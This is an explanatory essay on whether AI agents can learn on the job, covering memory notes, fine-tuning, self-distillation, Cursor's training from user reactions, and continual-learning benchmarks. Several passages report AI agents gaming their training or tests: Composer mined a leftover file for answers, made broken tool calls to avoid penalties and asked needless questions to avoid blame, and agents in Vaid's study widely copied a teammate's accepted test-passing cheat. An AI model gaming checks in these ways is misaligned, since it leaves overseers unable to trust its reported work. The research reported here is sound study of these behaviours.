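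This is a strong argument against keeping a complete record of every working day in the context window, but a much weaker one against a file of short notes, most of which stay on disk. Patel's other objection, which applies to notes of any length, is that they are like teaching the saxophone by letting a student try it once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to another beginner. The comparison fits skills that a model lacks, but an agent that already edits well only needs to be told this editor's preferences. It may still need something like practice to recognise which 40 seconds of a two-hour interview people will want to watch.

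### Forgetting, and products that learn from use

If training put the rule into the weights, the program would no longer have to find a note. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of good output and adjust the weights to make that output more probable. But the model uses the same weights for other tasks, so heavy training can overwrite earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An agent trained heavily on interview clips might write worse headlines.

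Fine-tuning can even damage the ability it is meant to improve. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical questions with sample answers that left out the reasoning. Its accuracy on such questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its responses became 29% shorter. The model had evidently learned to answer briefly, like the samples, and lost some of the reasoning it needed.

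Researchers can limit the damage by mixing old examples into the new training, penalising changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or leaving the original weights alone and training a small additional set. In principle, the last method would let each customer have its own small set of weights on top of a shared model.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has avoided the problem of scarce data by teaching one lesson to everybody. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trained it on these reactions in 2025. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing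 a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making suggestions only when programmers are at least 25% likely to accept them. The real reward is more complicated, but works on the same principle.

The training method needs reactions to the current model rather than an older one, so Cursor repeatedly released an updated model, collected reactions and trained again. Each round took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that programmers accepted rose by 28% relative to the previous rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) suggests that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, so the benefit was mostly that programmers saw fewer unwanted ones.

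Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours, and the training objective was the same for every request. The interview editor, by contrast, has given one correction, in words, about a preference other editors may not share.

In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours, using billions of tokens from users' sessions each time. In one comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small for the amount of experience used. All users' sessions went into training one shared model, and Cursor was only exploring versions for particular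 organisations.

Microsoft's Foundry platform comes closer to training a model for one customer. It lets companies use reinforcement learning to adapt supported models to their own data, as Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*. Experts can also rate and comment on records of what an agent did, which feeds into a cycle of changes and tests. So at least one large product can now change a model's weights for a single organisation. But this appears to be a project that a team has to set up and evaluate, and an editor's remark would not by itself change the model the next day.

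### Training a model to match itself

A newer method, *on-policy self-distillation*, relies on models learning well from their context windows. A model that has just read the editor's correction makes better clips than the same model without it. The method uses the model with the correction as the teacher and the model without it as the student, with both starting from the same weights.

To train the model on the clip rule, the student would get an interview, x, without the correction and produce a plan for a clip, y. The teacher would get the same interview and the correction, c. At each token in the student's plan, the teacher would calculate the probability of every possible next token. The training procedure would then adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, and repeat this with other interviews. Afterwards, the model should tend to keep the question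 without seeing the correction.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L(θ) = E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π(y|x, c)]

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the student gives to its own plan, π(y|x, c) is the probability that the teacher gives to the same plan, and E is the average over plans that the student produces. The loss is zero when the two agree completely.

Suppose that, when choosing where to start the clip, the student gives an 80% chance to the answer and 20% to the question, while the teacher gives 10% and 90%. For this one choice the loss is

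0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.36

If training moves the student to 15% and 85%, the loss falls to 0.01. Where the correction makes no difference, such as in the spelling of the guest's name, teacher and student already agree, so training has little to change. The method should therefore cause less forgetting than copying somebody else's finished clips, which differ from the model's own work in many irrelevant ways.

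Shenfeld and colleagues tested this using expert demonstrations instead of corrections. They trained a model with seven billion weights on chemistry questions, using software tools, and medical reasoning, one after another. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined soon after training moved on to the next.

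They also taught the model facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training, and compared this with giving an unchanged model the relevant article. The indirect questions were about consequences of the facts, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
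| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Unchanged model with the right article in its context | 91% | 100% |

The unchanged model did slightly better than the trained one, but it had the advantage of always receiving the right article, which a real search can't guarantee. Still, for facts that somebody has written down, changing the weights is little better than finding the right page.

Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and needed 2.5 times as much computation. Its results also depend on how well the teacher model can use the text it is given. In one family of models, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning on the version with three billion weights, but seven points better on the version with 14 billion. The student model can also copy the teacher's quirks, and it sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text. Self-distillation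 did not prevent all forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues left learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

An editor's comment, unlike a demonstration, comes after the attempt. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) treats both as versions of the same method, in which only the teacher sees the extra information. Cursor used comments in this way to build Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that tries to use a nonexistent tool, gets an error message and carries on. One such error among hundreds of steps barely affects the final score, so ordinary reinforcement learning does little to discourage it. Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and used the model with the reminder as the teacher for that step only.

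This is close to what the interview editor would want, but Cursor wrote such hints while building a model for all its customers. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a method that goes further by extracting lessons from records of a model in use, training them into the weights and repeating the cycle. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up and then distil what it learned into the base model. But a thumbs up for a whole week is a crude signal, because it would apply equally to the clips that kept the question and to any bad habits the editor hadn't noticed.

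### A model that edits its own weights

All these methods rely on a training procedure that calculates how to change each weight. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues instead had a model with 27 billion weights write programs that examined its own weights and replaced some of the values. They gave the model its graded answers to practice maths problems and a limited number of test runs. The software blocked the usual training calculations.

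Before the model submitted an edit, the researchers' software tested the edit once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions. Two of the other three edits made the model significantly more accurate, and the better one raised its score on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

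This result is striking because a model that can change its own weights while running could in principle do so on the job. However, the edits reduced a particular kind of failure. The original model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, and in one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. Reducing such failures is more like correcting a bad habit than learning the requirements of a particular workplace. Each session also started from the original weights, so the experiment did not test whether a model can keep building on earlier lessons for months.

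### Practising in simulations

A model can practise in a simulation as a violinist practises a difficult passage, but far faster and with thousands of copies practising at once. To make practice tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from working software. The model then had to rebuild the feature, and existing tests checked the result. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as it had for the previous version.

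The interview company could copy this idea by giving its agent old interviews without the clips the editor approved. The agent would propose its own clips and then see the editor's. This is good practice material, but it lacks a reliable test like the ones used to check rebuilt software, because a clip that differs from the published one may be just as good.

Models can also get better at the simulation without getting better at the work. During training, Composer 2.5 found a leftover file containing traces of a deleted function and used it to reconstruct part of the answer. Cursor's monitoring caught this, but a model rewarded for using such files practises finding them instead of doing the work.

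Patel suggests that a future agent might build its own simulations of a customer's work and rehearse in them overnight, which he calls "dreaming". EfficientZero, an earlier program, learned Atari games from about two hours of play, partly by simulating dozens of games for each step in the real one. But an Atari game has fixed rules that a program can learn to predict, whereas Composer's developers found that the hardest thing to simulate was the person using the software. If an agent rehearsed with a simulated editor who, unlike the real one, didn't care about questions, it would learn to make clips that the real editor rejects.

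### Watching, asking and earning trust

Apprentices learn by watching experts, and companies have started to record their employees so that models can learn in a similar way. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots. According to company memos described in a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, Meta's models struggled with routine operations such as choosing from dropdown menus. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also wanted agents to see "where we felt the need to intervene" and do better next time.

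The second aim is more promising for learning a job. A recording of ordinary work shows the model what an expert did but often not why, because a surgeon's or editor's reasons may never appear on the screen. An intervention marks the moment when the agent was about to go wrong and shows what the expert did instead.

Meta's programme had produced no known result by the autumn. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against it (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). On 22 June the company paused it while investigating how sensitive data had become readable by anyone at Meta (The Next Web, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026). The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

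Asking questions is easier to copy. An agent could ask the editor, "Always, or only when the answer makes no sense without it?" and save the reply with the rule. It would not feel the embarrassment that kept some salespeople from approaching their best colleagues. But it has to judge when a question is worth the editor's time, and training can distort that judgement. At one stage, Composer began asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed the model making fewer edits. A human assistant who asked about everything to avoid blame would create the same problem, though probably for only one manager.

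Employers can also give an agent more responsibility in stages, as the insurer did with its claims trainees. The editor might approve every clip at first, then only those about sensitive subjects, and eventually review a weekly sample. Unlike a trainee, though, the agent may change after earning the editor's trust, because its developer may replace the model, perhaps several times in a month. Cursor tests each new version of Composer before release, but a general programming test can't show whether an agent still follows one customer's rules. The interview company should therefore keep a set of old interviews with approved clips and run the agent on them after every update.

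In one respect, it is easier for a company to decide how far to trust AI agents than human trainees. If it runs 50 agents with the same model and notes, the record of one is good evidence about the others, whereas a manager has to assess 50 trainees separately.

### Copying what one agent has learned

Human workers cannot pass a skill to a colleague in a few seconds. At the call centre where meetings spread the best sellers' advice, the next group of recruits would have needed their own meetings. A lesson one AI agent learns can reach the others through a shared file by the next session, or through updated model weights by the next release. If 1,000 agents each receive one useful correction a day, each could in principle benefit from all 1,000.

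This advantage depends on the lesson being right for everybody who receives it. Suppose 60 out of 100 editors want the question in the clip and 40 want only the answer. A shared model that can't tell them apart, and whose training rewards accepted clips, does best by always keeping the question, which is wrong for 40 editors. If training instead makes the model match the editors' average behaviour, it will keep the question 60% of the time. It will then be right in

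0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of cases, little better than tossing a coin. A short note about each editor's preference could in principle make it right for all of them. Training on everyone's experience is better suited to general skills, such as finding the beginning of a question in a transcript or recognising when a note applies.

Companies also have a privacy reason to keep lessons separate. The experience behind the clip rule might include an unpublished interview. If a shared model is trained on that experience, some of it could appear in the output for a competitor. Removing a fact from the model's weights is much harder than deleting a note. Employees also have an interest in what their employer records, and the law varies by country. A law professor told Reuters that American federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers, while German courts have allowed keystroke logging only in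 exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime.

Copying also spreads bad lessons. Cursor originally excluded from Composer's training any example with an incorrect tool call. The model could therefore avoid a penalty on a task it was likely to fail by making a broken call, and training made such calls more common. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. They argue that real use exposes such tricks sooner than a simulation would, because users complain when the work doesn't get done. That is probably true of broken tool calls. If a model's clips win the editor's approval but slowly bore the audience, the problem could go unnoticed for much longer, and by then the habit might have spread to every copy. The editor can at least read a mistaken note and cross it out.

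### The human mechanisms and their counterparts

| Human mechanism | AI counterpart in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a correction the same day | The context window | Little, as long as the session lasts and the text fits |
| Remembering the correction next month | Saved notes, summaries and past cases | Reliable judgement about what to save and when to supply it |
| Developing a feel for the work | Training from use, as with Cursor's shared models, or on one company's data, as in Microsoft's Foundry | A proven way to learn from the few examples that one workplace provides |
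| Learning new skills without losing old ones | Self-distillation, replay of old examples, small additional sets of weights | Evidence from months of ordinary use, since some forgetting remains |
| Practising a particular weakness | Artificial tasks that a program can check | Realistic simulations of customers and managers, and tests for work without a clear right answer |
| Watching an expert | Training on recorded work | The expert's reasons, and recording that employees accept |
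| Asking a colleague | Clarifying questions | Training that rewards questions only when the answer is worth the interruption |
| Taking on harder work as trust grows | Review that the employer relaxes in stages | A track record that remains valid after the model changes |
| Teaching newcomers | Copying notes or weights to every agent | A dependable way to separate general lessons from private, local or mistaken ones |

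## Do AI agents improve with experience?

Most tests of AI agents cannot show whether an agent gets better at its job with experience, because they consist of unrelated tasks and measure only what the agent can already do.

### What a test of learning needs

The tasks in a test of learning must have enough in common that what an agent learns in one can help with another. The test also needs a control, because scores can rise for reasons other than learning. Suppose an insurer's agent settles 90% of simple claims correctly and 50% of hard ones. In January half the claims are hard, and the agent gets 70% right. In June only a quarter are hard, and it gets 80% right. Its score rose only because a smaller share of the claims were hard.

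The best control is the same agent doing the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. If the agent gets 85% of the June claims right with its memory and 80% without, its experience is worth five points. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide this difference by the room for improvement, so that they can compare gains on easy and hard work:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (best possible score − score without)

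For the June claims, this is (85 − 80) / (100 − 80), or 25%.

Second chances can look like learning too. An agent with a 30% chance of passing an assignment on any try has a 51% chance of passing at least once in two tries, even if it learns nothing from the first. Selection can also look like learning when an agent must pass one level of a task to reach the next. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each level of 40 easy tasks and a 20% chance of passing each level of 60 hard ones. It passes 48% of first levels, 72.5% of the second levels it reaches and 85% of the third levels it reaches, because most of the hard tasks have dropped out. Average output at Safelite rose in a similar way when weak installers quit.

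Agents may also forget what they have learned. *LifeMem* (2026) measures this as backward transfer, which compares an agent's score on a task just after learning it with its score on the same task after learning all the others. A drop in the score means the agent has forgotten something. *PATH-Bench* (2026) tested eight agents on programming and tool use, and found that immediate gains did not always last.

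Researchers can check that an agent hasn't just memorised answers by giving it new tasks of the same kind. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents stored memories during 100 tasks and then attempted 50 new ones without storing any more. They solved 47 to 49 of the new tasks with memory, depending on which memories they had kept, and 39 without it.

Few tests have human newcomers do the same sequence of tasks as the agent. Ideally they would, because it is hard to tell whether an agent's gain is large or small without a human gain to compare it with.

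### Ladders of professional assignments

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, uses assignments much like those an employee might get. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles. Each task has five levels. In one task, a team's chip uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first finds out which later bug fixes affect the chip. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the security of the result, and writes a notice for customers who have already bought chips. The later assignments draw on the earlier ones.

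Each system attempted all 120 tasks in a fixed order, with frozen weights and whatever notes and skills it had saved. If it failed a level, it moved on to the next task, and the failed task's remaining levels also counted as failures. In one run, each system had a single try at each level. In another, a system that failed was told which marking category caused the failure and could revise its work once.

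The best system was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using Opus 5. It passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one try and 47.7% with feedback and a revision. In the second run, it completed 28 of the 120 tasks. The median gain across 17 systems was 5.3 points. The other models included Claude Sonnet 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Developers have since released stronger models.

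Strict marking is one reason the scores are low. A submission had to satisfy every item on a checklist, which averaged 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth. If an agent had a 97% chance of satisfying each item, independently of the others, it would pass 56% of first levels and 32% of fifth levels.

These results are weak evidence about learning. The gain between the two runs combines the effects of feedback and a second try. Sonnet 5 gained 13.2 points and Opus 5 gained 5.5, but Sonnet 5 may have had more near misses to correct. In the run with feedback, the median pass rate among tasks that had cleared the previous level rose from 55% at the second level to 80% at the fifth, but, as the paper points out, the tasks that got that far were an increasingly favourable selection.

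*Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a matching run that resets the agent's memory before each task, but it does not report one. That run would detect only lessons carried from one task to another. To measure learning within a task, researchers would have to reset the memory before every level and also deal with the files and records left from earlier levels, where an agent without memory could look up much of its own work. There are also no scores for people, so nobody knows how a new employee would compare with 47.7%.

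The program around the model made a large difference to scores. Six models took the exam in two such programs and, with feedback, averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better use of saved experience might explain the gap, but so might better handling of files and tools.

### The same agent without its memory

Asawa and colleagues did run the control. In one of their six kinds of task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but dollars for other products. An agent that works out the names and units early needs fewer exploratory queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

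Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the largest gain, 25.4% of the room for improvement, with the full record of its earlier work in its context window. It gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full record and 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much. But Mem0, which stores short memories and retrieves the relevant ones, did as well as the full record with GPT-5.4, so the results do not show that summarising experience always loses something important.

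The agents often stuck to a mistaken early belief even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. On epidemiological studies, they hardly improved, apparently because coincidental patterns misled them, although experts had judged the task learnable. The models were from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the sequences contained only tens of problems. Keeping a full record is practical at that length but would become expensive over months of work.

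Memory can also make an agent worse. *XferAgent* (2026) proposes a way for agents to share experience and compares it with existing methods. With a model called Luna, all the existing methods scored below an agent with no memory on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. The proposed method did better than no memory on two other tests, but on one of them, a programming test, it solved only two more tasks out of 60.

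### Agents against human newcomers

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people who were equally new to the work. They wrote 20 text games with hidden rules that players could not have known beforehand. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but working hard does not. Agents played the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface.

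The table gives scores as a percentage of each game's reference score, which was the best possible score where the researchers could establish it. The gain is the average score on the last two or three attempts minus the average on the first two or three.

| Player | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| OpenCode with Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| OpenCode with GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | +23.8 |
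| Simple agent with Opus 5, full record of earlier attempts | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Simple agent with Opus 5, no memory of earlier attempts | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Student with the highest single score in each game | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Average student | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The simple agent improved only when it could remember earlier attempts, which is good evidence of learning. Claude Code and OpenCode are more flexible programs that let the model review earlier feedback and run calculations before acting. With strong models, they improved more than twice as much as the average student.

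Li and colleagues instead stress that the top students reached higher peak scores than any agent (84.3, against 81.8 for Claude Code). But the student figure uses the best of 21 to 30 students in each game, while each agent's figure averages its peaks over three runs. A fairer reading is that the best agents learned these games much better than a typical student and about as well as an exceptional one. The students could not use code, which put them at a disadvantage in games that reward calculation, and some stopped testing their ideas in later rounds.

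Half the games changed their characters, objects or layout between attempts but kept the same rules. To see how much this slowed learning, the researchers also had agents play those games without the changes. Sonnet 5's average improvement per attempt fell from 4.9 points to 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5's fell less, from 4.1 to 3.5. In the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences again.

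Written lessons sometimes stopped agents from finding better strategies. In a game about combining gems, one agent tried one combination of more valuable gems, which failed. The program that revised the agent's instructions then added a rule against all such combinations, including one that would have worked. An agent that keeps the original record can at least check how much evidence supports a rule.

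### Verdicts, corrections and misleading lessons

Office work varies from day to day, unlike the hidden rules in a game. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) put agents in a simulated company as interns, with tasks such as auditing transactions and attending meetings. After the first day, the agents learned which checkpoints they had missed and wrote down lessons. On the second day, they got the same types of task with different details.

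| Model and tasks | Share of checkpoints passed on day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, easy | 61% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, hard | 20% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1, easy | 40% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 21% | 24% |

Fu and colleagues explain that agents made few mistakes on easy tasks and so had few lessons to take into the second day. An agent might also fail at a different checkpoint the next day, where its lessons were irrelevant or misleading. Hard tasks produced more lessons, some of which helped. This explanation is plausible, but no agent did the second day's tasks without memory, so those tasks may just have been harder or easier than the first day's. Both models are also old, and the gains on hard tasks were only three or four points.

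Hints from people helped far more. When the researchers gave GPT-4o advice on how to approach some of the hard tasks, its score on them rose from 24% to 83%. The model could evidently do much of the work once it was told how to approach it, but it could not learn the approach from its own failures.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) compared two kinds of feedback in *Learning on the Job*. Their agents handled each of 97 simulated requests from bank customers four times, in a new conversation each time. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents. One group kept nothing between conversations. A second was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and a third was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agents that got feedback turned it into short written rules, which they could search later.

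| Feedback kept in memory | Mistral Large, success rate | Mistral Large, requests solved at least once | Claude Sonnet 5, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 24.8% |
| Verdict only | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | Not tested |
| Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 39.7% |

For Mistral Large, verdicts on whether it had succeeded raised the success rate to 1.6 times the level without memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times that level. Verdicts helped less partly because an agent that succeeds 6.4% of the time can already guess that it has failed, so a verdict gives it only about a third of a bit of information on average.

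The average success rates understate the improvement because they include the first round, when the agents had no experience of the requests. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 requests in the first round and 23 in the fourth, and Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. However, Mistral Large repeated a success in the next round only 65% of the time with corrections, compared with 88% with verdicts alone. With verdicts alone, it had fewer successes to repeat, and most were on requests it could sometimes solve without memory.

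All three researchers work for the Memory Company, which built the memory system they tested. They released the data and the test program, but ran each condition only once. The feedback was always correct, unlike much of what a real bank would get from customers and staff.

A bigger limitation is that the agents improved only on requests they had already seen. They went through the whole set before repeating any request, so by the end of the first round their memory held lessons from most of the other requests, but they did no better in that round than agents without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because the requests had little in common. The experiment therefore shows that a correction can help when the same problem comes back, which happens often in customer service. It doesn't show that a correction makes an agent better at banking in general.

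The rules carried over from one model to another. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with rules written by Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0% when it learned from its own corrections. Sonnet 5 also improved, to 31.4%, with rules written by the weaker Mistral Large.

### Learning to cheat from teammates

Agents that share their work can pass on bad habits as well as useful rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Vaid told them not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could honestly report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, or they could dishonestly write code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

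Most of the 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

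An agent that sees a teammate cheat learns a method that works and also gets a sign that cheating is acceptable. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96% to 68%. Approval mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat without it. Approval could also have an effect when agents had no example to copy. Of 68 agents working alone who were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated.

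People also break rules more readily when others do. Vaid cites experiments showing this, including one on littering in public places. Littering among strangers is only a loose parallel to misconduct at work, where colleagues know each other and a worker who copies a fraud can lose the job. Weiss suspected a milder workplace example, in which factory workers felt pressure not to outpace the standard. Newcomers to a workplace can learn what the group tolerates as well as how to do the work.

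The AI agents' habit of cheating lasted mainly while the example of cheating was still in the context window. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty team record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents from one planted cheater, reaching 30% of agents on the first problem after three further rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

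An employer could probably stop most of this cheating by starting a new session, as long as the next agent would not find the accepted cheat in a shared record. Warnings also helped, especially early ones. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test before the system had accepted a cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after acceptance. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see.

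## Must AI learn on the job to do whole jobs?

AI agents can improve with experience, at least over tens of tasks in a test. An employer needs to know whether they improve enough, and at the right things, to take over a job from a person. Dwarkesh Patel thinks they do not. After more than a hundred hours of building AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, Patel (2025) rated the models 5 out of 10 at this work and kept employing people. The argument in that essay and its sequels runs roughly as follows:

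1. Workers are valuable mainly because they get better at their particular job.
2. Written notes cannot carry most of what they learn to somebody else.
3. AI systems have only notes and a temporary context window to learn with.
4. AI systems therefore cannot do whole jobs as well as people.
5. Once they can learn on the job, all their copies will pool their experience, and their value will jump.

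Each claim holds for some kinds of work much better than for others.

### What a worker's improvement is worth

Patel writes that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and pick up small efficiencies. The Safelite records only partly support this. Installers' output rose by about half, so newcomers were already fitting roughly two-thirds as many windshields as they later would. METR's comparison supports Patel better, because maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors, but it covers only four short tasks.

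A person who stayed at the first month's level would still be a bad hire, because employers set wages expecting improvement. In the invented payback example, the employer would lose $350 a week if the newcomer never improved. An AI agent that never improved either, but produced the same $650 of value for $50, would earn the employer $400 a week after subtracting the same $200 for colleagues' time.

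An agent's inability to learn matters most when it needs a lot of help. A trainee needs less help every month, but an agent that doesn't retain corrections needs as much in its fiftieth week as in its first. If checking and redoing its work took $700 of an editor's time a week, the agent would not be worth using even if it were free. Patel's complaint is similar. In 2025, Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript but could not learn Patel's preferences, so Patel kept paying a person to do it.

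### The saxophone

Patel's case against notes relies mainly on a comparison with learning the saxophone. A child normally learns to play by blowing, listening and adjusting, not by reading notes about another beginner's single try. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel imagines an endless line of beginners, each writing notes for the next, and concludes that nothing they could write would let the next one play well on the first try.

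That is surely right about the saxophone, since control of breath and fingers is like Polanyi's sense of balance on a bicycle. But a language model is seldom a complete beginner at office work, so it is closer to a professional saxophonist joining a new band. A written note that the band slows down for the second chorus would help that player immediately, although it would not convey the band's sense of rhythm.

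People who already know a trade can learn a lot from words. At the call centre where salespeople wrote down their partners' advice, most of the increase in revenue remained 20 weeks later. Also, nobody in the saxophone example can change the instrument, but an office can improve its forms and checks for AI agents, much as the car plant's managers fixed problems before the second shift arrived.

Some of Patel's experience points to badly written notes more than to a limit on what notes can hold. After Claude Code summarized a long session, it would often undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented this. Bad notes are a weaker explanation for Patel's trouble writing essays with a model. The model's suggestions were bad until Patel had rewritten several paragraphs in full, and then they became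 good. Patel could save those paragraphs as examples for the next session, but an editor who has worked with someone for a year has seen far more than a few rewritten paragraphs.

### More context and better memory

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Patel in the newsletter Interconnects that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Lambert accepts that language models will not learn as people do, but thinks they don't have to. They already adapt quickly to whatever is in the context window, and hardly anyone has given them all the relevant material from a job. GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything Lambert had written for the newsletter came to 500,000 tokens, few enough to fit in an existing window, though Lambert had not tried it. Lambert expected products to get better at managing such material in 2026 and to seem to adapt rapidly in 2027.

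*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar forecast because newer models use their notes more sensibly. Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about apples, while Claude ignored it. An agent with six months of notes would have to judge which ones are relevant hundreds of times a day.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel takes seriously the idea that if an employee needs six months to become productive, a model might hold six months of work in its context window. Patel has doubts, partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel tentatively infers from this that skill at short tasks may not extend to long ones. Patel also argues that people learn by compressing experience into general lessons, and that remembering every detail can get in the way of understanding.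 The benefit of compression is doubtful for current models over short periods, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more from a full record of its work than from its own notepad in the test by Asawa and colleagues.

Lambert's answer works best for jobs that leave good records. A podcast company has every clip its editors approved and can see how many people watched each one. A surgical team that works almost in silence leaves much less of a record, and a larger context window can't provide information that nobody wrote down.

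Patel's claim that AI systems have only notes and context is also less true than it was in June 2025. Cursor now trains shared models on what users do, and Microsoft lets a company adapt a model's weights to its own data. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes HOPE, an experimental Google model in which some weights change quickly in response to new information while others stay steady. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". HOPE had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google had not tested whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

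### Do people learn by trial and error?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with Patel that learning on the job matters, but thinks AI falls short only in degree. In a comment on Patel's essay, Greenblatt guesses that people mostly notice when something went well or badly and then learn a lot from that one case. They may notice from a colleague's reaction or by looking at the result themselves. Reinforcement learning could work the same way. Current AI judges its own work less reliably than people do and learns less from each attempt, but Greenblatt expects both to improve.

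This is a good description of how a blueberry picker gets faster, but it doesn't fit well when somebody tells a claims trainee that a plan requires a doctor's referral. It also leaves out the new sellers at the Chinese cosmetics counters, who learned more from colleagues than from their own practice. Greenblatt allows for people working out why something went well or badly. But instruction and imitation can teach someone before there is any result to judge, and a better-organised workplace can raise output even if the worker learns nothing.

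People are not very reliable judges of their own work either, as Davis and colleagues found with physicians. Workplaces partly make up for this with reviewers, customers and more experienced coworkers, and an employer could give AI agents the same help.

Correcting Greenblatt's account makes the prospects for AI look better in one way. Language models are already good at following instructions or copying examples in the context window, but they need a great many attempts to learn from results alone. The more of a job people learn by being told and shown, the less an agent has to discover for itself, provided it can remember what it was told.

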